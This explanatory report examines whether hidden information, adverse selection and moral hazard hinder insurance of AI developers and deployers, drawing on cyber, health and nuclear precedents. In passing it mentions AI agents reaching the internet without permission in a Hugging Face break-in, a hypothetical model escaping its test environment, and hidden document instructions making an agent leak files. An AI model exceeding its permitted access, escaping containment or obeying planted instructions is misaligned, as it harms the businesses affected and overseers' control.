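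Government institutes can learn more if developers give them access. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, using its own increasingly difficult tasks. The institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, pointed out that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems. An insurer would particularly want to know that, because many of the businesses it covers have defences.

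A model's behaviour is harder for outsiders to study, because the model may misbehave only rarely or only in a particular setting. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported that, apart from the omissions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

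The researchers saw far more than an ordinary underwriter would, but they had only six days. Jackson and Ford report that the researchers had well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model called Sol, which had been involved in the incident. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran most of the agents, and OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had started weeks earlier.

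Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, wrote that the team's understanding changed greatly near the end of the visit, when the team received much more complete data. If the visit had ended a few days earlier, the team might have published a quite different account.

METR has since described what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Such an investigation would narrow the knowledge gap between the developer and a few trusted outsiders. Insurers would benefit only if investigators could share their findings with them, and a regulator would need enough staff who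 could understand the results.

A developer can also hire an outside organization to examine how its models behave, as Anthropic has done, but the developer usually decides what the outsiders can see and for how long. In the OpenAI case, the company chose both the investigators and the period they could examine. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argued afterwards that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to arrange such reviews voluntarily.

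### Does the developer's knowledge improve the prediction of losses?

Azevedo and colleagues could measure how much genetic scores improved on insurers' predictions because they had genetic and medical data on the same people. An equivalent study for AI would predict each model's later losses from what outsiders knew on a certain date, then check whether adding the developer's private test results improved the predictions.

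Such a study would be difficult because there are few frontier models and few large losses, and developers keep changing both the models and the tests. Losses also depend on how customers use the models, so a risky model used only to draft emails might produce fewer claims than a safer one that controls bank accounts. A researcher would need records from developers, deployers and insurers, covering the same models over the same months.

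The evidence so far suggests that worrying test results don't always lead to large losses. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on some hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed its release. Developers have also recorded thousands of incidents that did no known harm. These examples show why an insurer can't simply convert a high score on a dangerous-capability test into a high premium. Test results may still help predict losses, since safeguards may have prevented some harm and some may not have come to light yet.

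However, developers' results don't have to be very good to improve on what AI insurers have now. An AI insurer that knows only a developer's revenue, customer numbers and security certificates has nothing as informative as the blood pressure reading that a critical illness insurer gets. Even a rough internal measure of how often safeguards fail could therefore be valuable, though less so to an insurer that had already hired good testers.

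Developers are most likely to know more than insurers or regulators about routine failures, especially just after changing a model. Suppose a developer sells a travel-booking agent and pays for any refund that the agent promises by mistake. The agent handles two million conversations a year, and each mistake costs $1,000. The old version made a mistake in one of every 50,000 conversations, so the developer's insurer expects 40 claims a year, or $40,000. The developer's tests show that the new version makes a mistake in one of every 10,000. If the insurer doesn't know this, it will charge for $40,000 of losses and pay out $200,000.

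But the developer won't keep this advantage for long. Within three months, the insurer should see about 50 claims instead of the ten it expected, which is far too many to be bad luck. It can then raise the price at renewal. A new model might restore the developer's advantage, and the advantage would last longer if claims took a year to arrive. Still, for failures this common, claims records can eventually give the insurer much of the information in the developer's test results.

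With catastrophes, it is closer to the truth that neither the developer nor the insurer can predict the loss. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that one of its models will cause $5 billion in damage, but admits the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The fair annual premium could then be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million. If the insurer has the same estimate and the same doubts, it may charge a lot or refuse to sell, but there is no adverse selection.

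Insurers can't determine the risk of catastrophe from claims either. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the annual risk is 1%, and about 99% if it is 0.1%. A decade would probably pass without one in either case, so a clean record would tell an insurer little about which risk it faced, even though one is ten times the other.

However, a developer can know that a catastrophe has become more likely without knowing how likely it is. If tests show that its new model can escape from a test environment that contained the previous one, the developer might raise its estimate of the risk from 1% to 2%. Even if both figures are badly wrong, the developer has a reason to buy more cover at last year's price, which an insurer that hasn't seen the results may still offer. The insurer could reduce this advantage by asking how test results have changed since the last renewal and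 by running its own tests on the new model.

The Hugging Face break-in falls between a routine failure and a catastrophe. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted it, but some staff had seen warning signs that were not visible to any insurer. If an underwriter had asked OpenAI in June whether agents had been reaching the internet without permission, the answer might have depended on which team received the question.

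## How do insurers treat AI risk, and is adverse selection the reason?

Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sell separate AI cover. Insurers can't yet estimate what AI losses will cost, and they fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Both problems would exist even if customers hid nothing, so adverse selection is probably not the main reason for the exclusions. But it could get worse as more businesses have to decide whether to buy AI cover separately.

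### What the exclusions take away

Most business policies have covered some AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". If a furniture shop's chatbot libels a competitor, the shop's general liability policy may well pay, even though the insurer didn't consider chatbots when it set the premium. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

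An AI exclusion is policy wording that removes cover for losses connected with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). If a manufacturer used a chatbot to write the instructions for a ladder and a customer fell after following them, the insurer might refuse to pay.

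The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an even broader exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover under this wording because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

More than 60 American insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests by April, according to a news report cited by CSIS. Approval allows insurers to use the exclusions but doesn't require them to. AIG filed an exclusion and said it had no current plans to use it. Other insurers cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the policy's overall limit.

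CSIS also reproduces a grid from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. Cover is available for only 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for another nine, and marked as excluded for the other 90. Counting combinations overstates the gap, because a business needs each risk covered only once. It wouldn't expect its cyber policy to cover physical injuries, for example.

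### What can a business that uses AI buy?

The specialists' policies name AI losses explicitly. They differ mainly in their triggers, the events that make a policy pay:

- Munich Re has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the model does worse. For one insured system, a tool that screens mortgage applications, Munich Re evaluated the performance itself.
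- Armilla covers poor performance, false or inaccurate output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. It assesses the model before insuring it, and two syndicates at Lloyd's of London back its policies.
- Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Its policy responds to legal claims made while the policy is in force. Testudo also compiles data on AI lawsuits.
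- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million per customer. The customer must first get a certificate under AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and outside testers re-evaluate its system every quarter.

Some general business insurers are moving in the same direction. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley now ask customers how they govern their AI before agreeing to insure them.

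The insurer AXA XL limits its AI cover to companies that develop or run their own generative models. This excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, although CSIS thinks they need cover most. The restriction makes sense for the insurer because a company that runs its own model can show how it trained and tested the model, while a ChatGPT customer knows little about either.

That customer may also have to bear most of any loss. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms. A business that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because of a fault in it could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The usual exception is for copyright and other intellectual property claims against the customer, which several developers promise to cover.

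Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers were dividing AI risk by type. Munich Re's marketing concentrates on models whose performance gets worse over time, and the insurer Coalition's on deepfakes. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public material named it, so their results are an upper limit on what the policies would pay for. They also found many threats that older policies neither clearly covered nor excluded. For example, if a criminal hides instructions in a document that make an AI agent leak a company's files, it isn't clear whether that counts as "unauthorized access" under a cyber policy.

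A $25 million limit may be plenty for a business with a customer-service chatbot. CSIS calls specialist insurers' limits small next to lawsuits that run into billions of dollars, but the billion-dollar cases it describes are against frontier developers.

### What cover do OpenAI and Anthropic have?

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, arranged by the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. The amount may have changed since then, but it was small for a company facing several very large lawsuits. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that music publishers sued Anthropic in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. They sought over $3 billion in that single copyright case, more than ten times OpenAI's cover.

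Anthropic has already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in another copyright case. It disclosed more about its insurance on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, and that insuring Anthropic's directors and officers against lawsuits was getting more expensive.

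The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses, such as a customer's legal costs and damages, with no upper limit. An insurer that covers such a promise can't tell from the contract how large the worst loss could be.

Anthropic has warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for larger disasters (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to its prospectus, a single insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity (the money insurers are willing to put behind a kind of risk) or the expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

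Companies list many possible disasters in a prospectus partly because investors could sue over any they left out. The warning therefore doesn't show that any insurer has refused Anthropic a policy. The settlement and the rising cost of directors' liability insurance are better evidence because they have already happened.

Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer owned by its only customer. Hidden information isn't a problem between a company and its own captive, but the company still bears the risk. If the captive buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers), the reinsurer has to work out how dangerous the models are.

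A very rich developer may not be willing to pay much for insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about 1% of that, and the coverage from a policy the size of OpenAI's would equal about 0.2%. As described earlier, a market survived some adverse selection when firms would pay 1.3 times their expected loss, but collapsed when they would pay only the expected loss. If developers are closer to the second case, a little hidden information could stop them from buying. But Anthropic can't treat all that money as a reserve, because it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

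### Why are insurers pulling back?

Five explanations are common, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Adverse selection | The keenest buyers are the worst risks, and insurers offer cover to those who can prove they are safer |
| Missing loss data | Insurers exclude AI whatever the applicant's quality, and return as claims records build up |
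| Losses that strike many clients at once | Insurers cover a customer's own mistakes but not the failure of a model that many customers share |
| Sums too large for the market | Small businesses can get enough cover, but frontier developers can't |
| Unsettled law | Insurers avoid liabilities that courts haven't ruled on |

The exclusions in general liability policies fit the missing-data explanation best. An insurer can choose which customers get the ISO wording, but the wording makes no exception for customers with good controls. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". An insurer that hasn't tried to price a risk has no reason yet to think its riskiest customers are hiding information.

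Insurers don't seem especially suspicious of their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. If insurers were excluding AI because they feared hidden bad risks, we would expect underwriters to be more worried.

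Adverse selection is also a weak explanation for excluding AI from a policy that businesses need for other reasons. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 general liability customers. AI-related claims average $500 a year for each of 900 customers and $10,500 for each of the other 100, so the overall average is $1,500. With silent cover, every premium includes that $1,500. A low-risk business might value the AI cover at only $650, but it won't give up its whole policy to avoid overpaying by $850, because its landlord and customers require liability insurance.

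Now suppose the insurer excludes AI and sells AI cover back as an option for $1,500. If the customers know their own risk, the 900 safer ones decline, and the insurer has to charge the rest $10,500 each. The exclusion has created an adverse selection problem that barely existed before. A specialist that sells standalone AI cover has the same problem from the start.

Loss data are scarce. CSIS illustrates how widely losses vary with four cases that have little in common. A chatbot's mistake cost an airline C$812, criminals used a deepfake to defraud the engineering firm Arup of $25 million, a plaintiff is seeking $110 million from Google for defamation, and Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. An insurer that covered only chatbot refunds would face a much narrower range of losses.

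Some insurers would avoid covering AI risk even with good data because they fear simultaneous losses. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of AI. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about $10 million in claims a year, and claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows mathematically that adding more customers doesn't remove the risk from shared failures.

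Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford one developer's mistake causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. We would expect this advice if insurers are worried about one failure causing many losses at once. If insurers follow it, a business could be insured against its own AI agent's mistakes but not against a failure of the underlying model it shares with other businesses.

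The size of possible losses matters most for developers. Kalinich said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover them. A single large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance, but the most coverage we can see for a frontier developer is in the low hundreds of millions. The insurance industry evidently has more money than that and chooses not to risk it on AI, so we still need one of the other explanations for that choice.

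The law on AI liability is unsettled. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it isn't clear whether the developer or the user is responsible when an AI system loses money on a transaction it makes for the user, according to 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] "AI 사고, 감당 못한다"⋯앤트로픽의 '94쪽 경고'*. Courts may also refuse to enforce clauses that limit a developer's liability. OpenAI, defending a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, argues that ChatGPT is a service and that product liability law doesn't apply to it.

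Court rulings can also surprise policyholders. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Munich Re's policy avoids much of this uncertainty because a measured error rate triggers payment, so no court has to decide who was at fault. That may be one reason it has been on sale since 2018, while most AI liability cover is much newer.

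So far there is little direct evidence of adverse selection in AI insurance. No public claims data show that riskier businesses buy more of it. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats. This suggests that demand isn't limited to the riskiest businesses, although saying they needed cover didn't commit respondents to buying it. The specialist insurers' inspections are consistent with adverse selection, but an insurer would also inspect a model to encourage care or to learn how often it fails.

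An insurer could apply Einav and Finkelstein's test the next time it raises its prices by checking whether the average claim rises among customers who renew.

### Would better information bring insurers back?

Allen argues in a September 2026 paper for CSIS that the most basic problem is a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models a business uses, what it uses them for or whether its controls exist, so they can't price adverse selection or moral hazard. Allen argues that solving this problem would make every other one easier to solve.

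The argument relies on nine conditions for insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of them outright. CSIS lists two of the three as the size of the largest possible loss and unequal information. It gives the third as the frequency of losses at one point in its text and as their average size at another. Either way, only one of the three failures, unequal information, is about what customers know and insurers don't.

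CSIS also conflates customers withholding information with insurers not collecting it. Its evidence that customers know more than insurers includes the Lloyd's survey, in which insurers admitted that they collected little data on how customers used AI. If insurers have hardly asked, we don't know how much customers would hide, and some businesses may not know the answers themselves.

The argument that insurers' limited capacity matters more than adverse selection is strongest for frontier developers. Even if an insurer and a developer both knew that the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss was 1%, the insurer would collect a premium of about $50 million and still need access to $5 billion, with very few similar customers to share the cost. Better information can't change that unless it also shows how to make the loss smaller or less likely.

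CSIS partly concedes this by recommending that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses the private market can't absorb. Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the research, also has an interest in the question. It promotes licensed organizations that would check AI systems independently, which is the remedy CSIS recommends for the information problem.

Still, capacity depends partly on information. Investors are more willing to back a policy when they can estimate the worst case, and an insurer that can't tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk will keep more money in reserve or refuse coverage. For deployers, whose losses are mostly small enough to insure, lack of information seems a more urgent problem than lack of capacity. Better information would probably raise coverage limits for developers too, but not by enough to cover a catastrophe.

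### How can insurers protect themselves?

An insurer's simplest defence against private information is to ask applicants for it. Each useful question on the application form lets the insurer split a risk class into smaller ones whose members have more similar risks. But a question helps only if the applicant knows the answer and gives it honestly.

The law gives applicants a reason to be honest. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose every circumstance that would influence a prudent insurer, or at least enough to show the insurer that it needs to ask further questions. The duty covers what senior managers and the people who arrange the insurance know, and what a reasonable search would have revealed. American rules vary by state, but a business usually has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully and needn't volunteer much else.

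The search requirement could matter a great deal for developers. Suppose OpenAI had bought a policy under the British act in June 2026, when some of its staff knew that an agent had been reaching parts of the internet that were off limits. Even if OpenAI's insurance manager didn't know, the insurer could have argued that the company failed to disclose this, provided a reasonable search would have revealed it.

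Under the act, if a business withheld information deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start, refuse every claim and keep the premium. If the failure was innocent or careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the full facts. For example, an insurer that charged $1 million but would have charged $4 million can pay a quarter of each claim.

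A business that hides a bad test result and pays a quarter of the right price gets only a quarter of the cover, which should remove most of the benefit of hiding it. But insurers tend to investigate only after a large claim, so a business that never makes one may never be caught.

A warranty is a promise in the policy that something will stay true, for example that a human approves every payment above $10,000. It discourages carelessness after the sale and helps reduce adverse selection, since a business that knows it can't keep the promise has a reason to go elsewhere. Under the British act, breaking a warranty generally suspends cover until the business corrects the breach. Warranties suit AI better than a single set of questions because a customer may change its model several times a year.

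Certificates such as AIUC-1 let safer businesses prove that they are safer. Insurers can use these certificates to tell safer businesses from riskier ones only if the riskier ones find them harder or more expensive to get. Quarterly testing stops businesses from relying on an old result. AIUC has a reason to pass companies, because it can sell policies only to those that pass, but lenient testing would lead to more claims.

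A customer's choice of deductible can reveal its risk, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory. Suppose an insurer offers $100,000 off the yearly premium to any customer that will pay the first $1 million of each loss. A business that expects one loss of at least $1 million every 50 years would pay an average of $20,000 a year under the deductible, so it should be interested. A business that expects one every two years would pay an average of $500,000 a year, so it should refuse.

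Insurers could also set prices from records of what a customer's AI agents actually do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes a way to do this. A program reads the agent's log and sorts each action into a type, such as reading a file, deleting data or moving money. It scores the action mainly on how hard it would be to reverse, and also on how much it could affect. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the likely claim:

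premium = expected claim × (1 + margin) + a charge based on the worst 5% of outcomes

In a simulated group of customers, the average pricing error was $569 per task with this approach, compared with $17,700 under a flat price for everyone who used the same product. The flat price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while subsidizing some financial businesses by up to $55,000. Mispricing of this kind drives safer customers away.

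The researchers created both the simulated customers and the rules that assigned their losses, so the small error is weak evidence of how well the method would work on real claims. On 5,000 real logs of coding agents, the score predicted which tasks would fail only modestly better than chance, with a result of 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers argue that an insurer can price an agent this way only if the agent has a defined job and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent doesn't produce comparable records.

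Logs mostly show what the deployer knows. They would show that a business lets its agent move money, but not that the developer's latest tests found a weakness in the safeguards. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers also test the systems and use the scores when setting prices. They compare this to cyber insurance, where a customer can hire friendly hackers to look for weaknesses.

### Did these defences work in cyber insurance?

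Cyber insurance is the closest precedent because insurers faced a new, fast-changing technology with little loss history. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s and covered little. Over the next two decades, the Insurance Services Office removed more and more digital losses from standard liability policies, and specialists sold separate cover for them. Large data breaches at companies such as Target, Sony Pictures and Equifax gave insurers more claims to learn from. By the late 2010s, cyber insurance was an ordinary product that brought in several billion dollars a year in the United States.

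The defences had much less effect on the customers' security. In a 2025 study that CSIS describes, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed as regulators. The insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance the criminals they insured against.

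Competition helps explain why insurers ask shallow questions. If one insurer demands an inspection and its rival accepts a short form, even a well-protected business may prefer the form because it is quicker. The insurer that inspects then loses low-risk customers along with high-risk ones. It can keep the low-risk ones only by offering a discount that outweighs the cost and trouble of the inspection.

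Cancellation for misstatement has worked in at least one case. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy after a ransomware attack on the company. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The company agreed to the cancellation. But the false answer was discovered only because of the attack, so the application form had not screened out a bad risk.

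Cyber insurers built a large market without ever learning much about their customers' security, which is evidence against the view that insurers need good information first. Customers' private information evidently didn't stop insurers from selling policies, perhaps because many customers couldn't predict their own losses either. CSIS accepts that the market succeeded commercially, but argues that it priced risk without reducing it, and that AI insurers should set up shared incident records, standards and independent checks from the beginning. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardized data on AI incidents.

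Trout and colleagues make a similar case and think AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. As a precedent, they cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity and which later wrote safety standards. Some of the co-authors work in insurance and would gain from a bigger market, so the forecast deserves some caution. Trout and colleagues admit that many of their recommendations depend on one another, which makes it hard for any one insurer to start.

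The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies and a dedicated market would develop, as it had for cyber risk. That seems plausible for deployers. It is less reassuring for frontier developers, because there are so few of them, whereas cyber insurers had thousands of customers to learn from.

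AI insurers have one advantage over early cyber insurers because they can run thousands of test conversations with a customer's agent before selling a policy, without inspecting the customer's whole computer network. This only helps if the tests predict claims well enough and customers agree to them. An insurer that requires testing can still lose business to one that only requires a questionnaire, at least until claims come in on the second insurer's policies.

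## Would compulsory insurance, shared pools or state cover help?

Compulsory insurance keeps low-risk customers from leaving, which stops the market from unravelling. This works well for health insurance because people can't control their genetic risk. AI developers are harder to insure this way because they can make their own models safer or more dangerous. If they all pay the same premium, a careless developer saves money on testing and the others help pay for the damage. A compulsory scheme therefore has to make each developer pay for some of its own losses, or give someone else a reason to monitor the developer.

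### What changes when every firm has to buy?

In the earlier example of firms facing a possible $100 million loss, the premium rose from $5 million to $8.125 million as the safer firms left, and 62.5% ended up uninsured. If the law makes every firm buy full cover, the average risk stays at 5% and the premium at $5 million.

| Firm's yearly risk | Fair price | If insurance is voluntary | If insurance is compulsory |
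|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2m | Uninsured | Pays $5m, overpaying by $3m |
| 5% | $5m | Uninsured | Pays $5m, the fair price |
| 8% | $8m | Pays $8.125m | Pays $5m, underpaying by $3m |

Firms in the example value cover at 1.3 times their expected loss, so insuring all of them is worth an average of $1.5 million per firm each year beyond the cost of claims, compared with about $0.9 million in the voluntary market. But firms with a risk below 3.85% would rather go uninsured than pay $5 million, so the law makes them worse off. If running costs came to more than 30% of claims, compulsory cover would cost more than it was worth to the firms as a whole.

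The amount of compulsory cover matters too. If the law requires only $20 million and leaves the other $80 million to the market, the voluntary part unravels exactly as before, and 62.5% of firms go without it.

Compulsory insurance can be priced differently for different buyers. Most countries make drivers buy liability insurance but let insurers charge riskier drivers more. In the example, every firm pays $5 million only because the insurer can't tell which firms are riskier.

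### Why can health insurers ignore genes?

In the Netherlands, nearly everyone has to buy basic health insurance, and insurers must accept all applicants and charge everyone the same price for the same policy. If every Dutch adult learned their genetic risk of heart disease, people with good scores couldn't drop their basic cover, and people with bad scores couldn't buy twice as much of it. The average claim and the premium would therefore stay about the same. People with good scores would pay more than the fair price for their risk, but the extra money would go to people with bad scores, so the country would lose little overall. Britain's National Health Service avoids the problem because it is funded by taxes, and what people pay doesn't depend on their health.

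Dutch insurers still prefer healthy customers, because a sick customer pays the same premium and costs more. The government reduces this incentive by transferring money from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones. Some selection remains, since customers can accept a higher deductible for a lower premium, which appeals mostly to people who expect to stay well. In life insurance, by contrast, customers decide both whether to buy and how much, so a bad genetic result can affect both decisions.

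### How does a developer differ from a carrier?

Charging a Huntington's carrier the average price doesn't change her genetic risk, but a developer's risk depends partly on how it behaves. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from building AI isn't fixed. The risk of misuse, he writes, depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, and the risk of losing control depends on how carefully it trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

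Moral hazard requires only that care makes some difference to the outcome, and even people much more pessimistic than Amodei could accept that. It does not require his stronger claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this claim rather than arguing for it.

Suppose each of 100 firms has an 8% yearly chance of losing $100 million and can cut it to 4% by spending $2 million a year on testing. Testing is worthwhile for an uninsured firm because it prevents an average of $4 million a year in losses. Suppose the law then makes every firm buy full cover at the same price. If they all test, the premium is $4 million, so each firm pays $6 million in total. A firm that stops testing saves $2 million and raises the shared premium by only $40,000. Every firm has the same reason to stop,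 and if they all do, the premium rises to $8 million. Each firm then pays $2 million more than if they had all tested, and accidents are twice as likely.

### How can insurers restore the reason to be careful?

With a $10 million deductible, testing saves a firm an average of $400,000 a year, much less than it costs. Testing would pay for itself on average only if the deductible exceeded $50 million, half the total loss, though a risk-averse firm would start testing at a somewhat lower deductible. A young company might be unable to pay $50 million.

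A retrospective premium is an extra charge that the insurer collects after a loss. If a firm had to pay $5.5 million a year for ten years after an accident, it would have a similar reason to test, but it wouldn't need all the money at once. This fails if the accident bankrupts the firm.

A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own. Suppose five of the firms form one and share every loss equally. A firm that tests spends $2 million, but its share of the savings is only $800,000, so it has no reason to test by itself. But the other four members save $3.2 million between them, so they have a strong reason to make it test. If the mutual requires testing, each member pays $2 million and saves $4 million. The mutual therefore has a reason to write safety rules and send inspectors, even though each member would be tempted to break the rules.

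Trout reports that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than insurers owned by investors, and that they account for nearly all the prominent cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators. Mutual ownership may not be the cause, though, because industries whose members can easily check each other's work may also be more likely to form mutuals.

### How do nuclear operators share the risk?

American nuclear operators use both a pool of insurers and retrospective premiums. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of plant owners to encourage private investment. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives these figures for 2025:

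| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for premiums from each site | $500m per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158m per reactor, or $15bn in total |
| Surcharge, if a court finds the other layers may not be enough | The same owners | Up to about $7.9m per reactor, or $750m in total |
| Further relief | Congress decides whether to provide it | No fixed amount |

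The first three layers add up to more than $16 billion. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the limit, for the private insurance. Only one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells it. According to Trout, the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what its inspectors find. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

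After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs. They had $140 million available at the time, so the accident didn't test the retrospective premiums.

Owners of large reactors all pay the same retrospective premium per reactor, including the owner of the reactor that failed (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The premiums therefore give each owner little extra reason to run its own plant safely, but a good reason to watch the others, whose accidents could cost it $158 million for each reactor it owns. Owners also have a reason to prevent serious accidents because they would probably lose the reactor, whereas an AI developer might be able to fix a faulty model and put it back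 on sale within days.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have priced the risk quite well with very little data. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). That proved roughly right, whereas the latest government estimate at the time was once every 20,000 reactor-years. However, the comparison rests on only a few events because serious accidents are rare, and a reactor changes much less from year to year than a developer's models do.

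Trout also gives insurers part of the credit for the large fall in critical safety incidents at American plants. Government inspectors and the industry's own reviewers were working on the same problem, so it's hard to say how much insurers contributed.

### What would Trout require of AI developers?

Trout proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policies couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or widespread damage caused by AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

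A developer couldn't meet the requirement by using a captive, an insurer that it owns. Trout expects that the richest developers would otherwise insure themselves and leave smaller ones struggling to find cover. A captive is also too close to its parent company to challenge how the parent manages risk.

Trout thinks a broader requirement would achieve less. If many developers and deployers had to buy about $100 million of cover, insurers would probably compete to sell it and then learn the right price from claims. They would have little reason to study catastrophes in advance, and would exclude them if the law allowed it.

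Cover of $2 billion would be hard to find. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18–30 million a year. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million.

He therefore suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they don't. The association would be a pool through which the government forced insurers to offer cover. Its premiums would be higher than those of a mutual, which returns its surplus to its members. A mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers, who employ most of the people who understand the risks.

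The newest version is *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist. In their plan, the mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that lawsuits alone can't do this, because most end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from compulsory AI insurance, although Trout did his original research before he joined.

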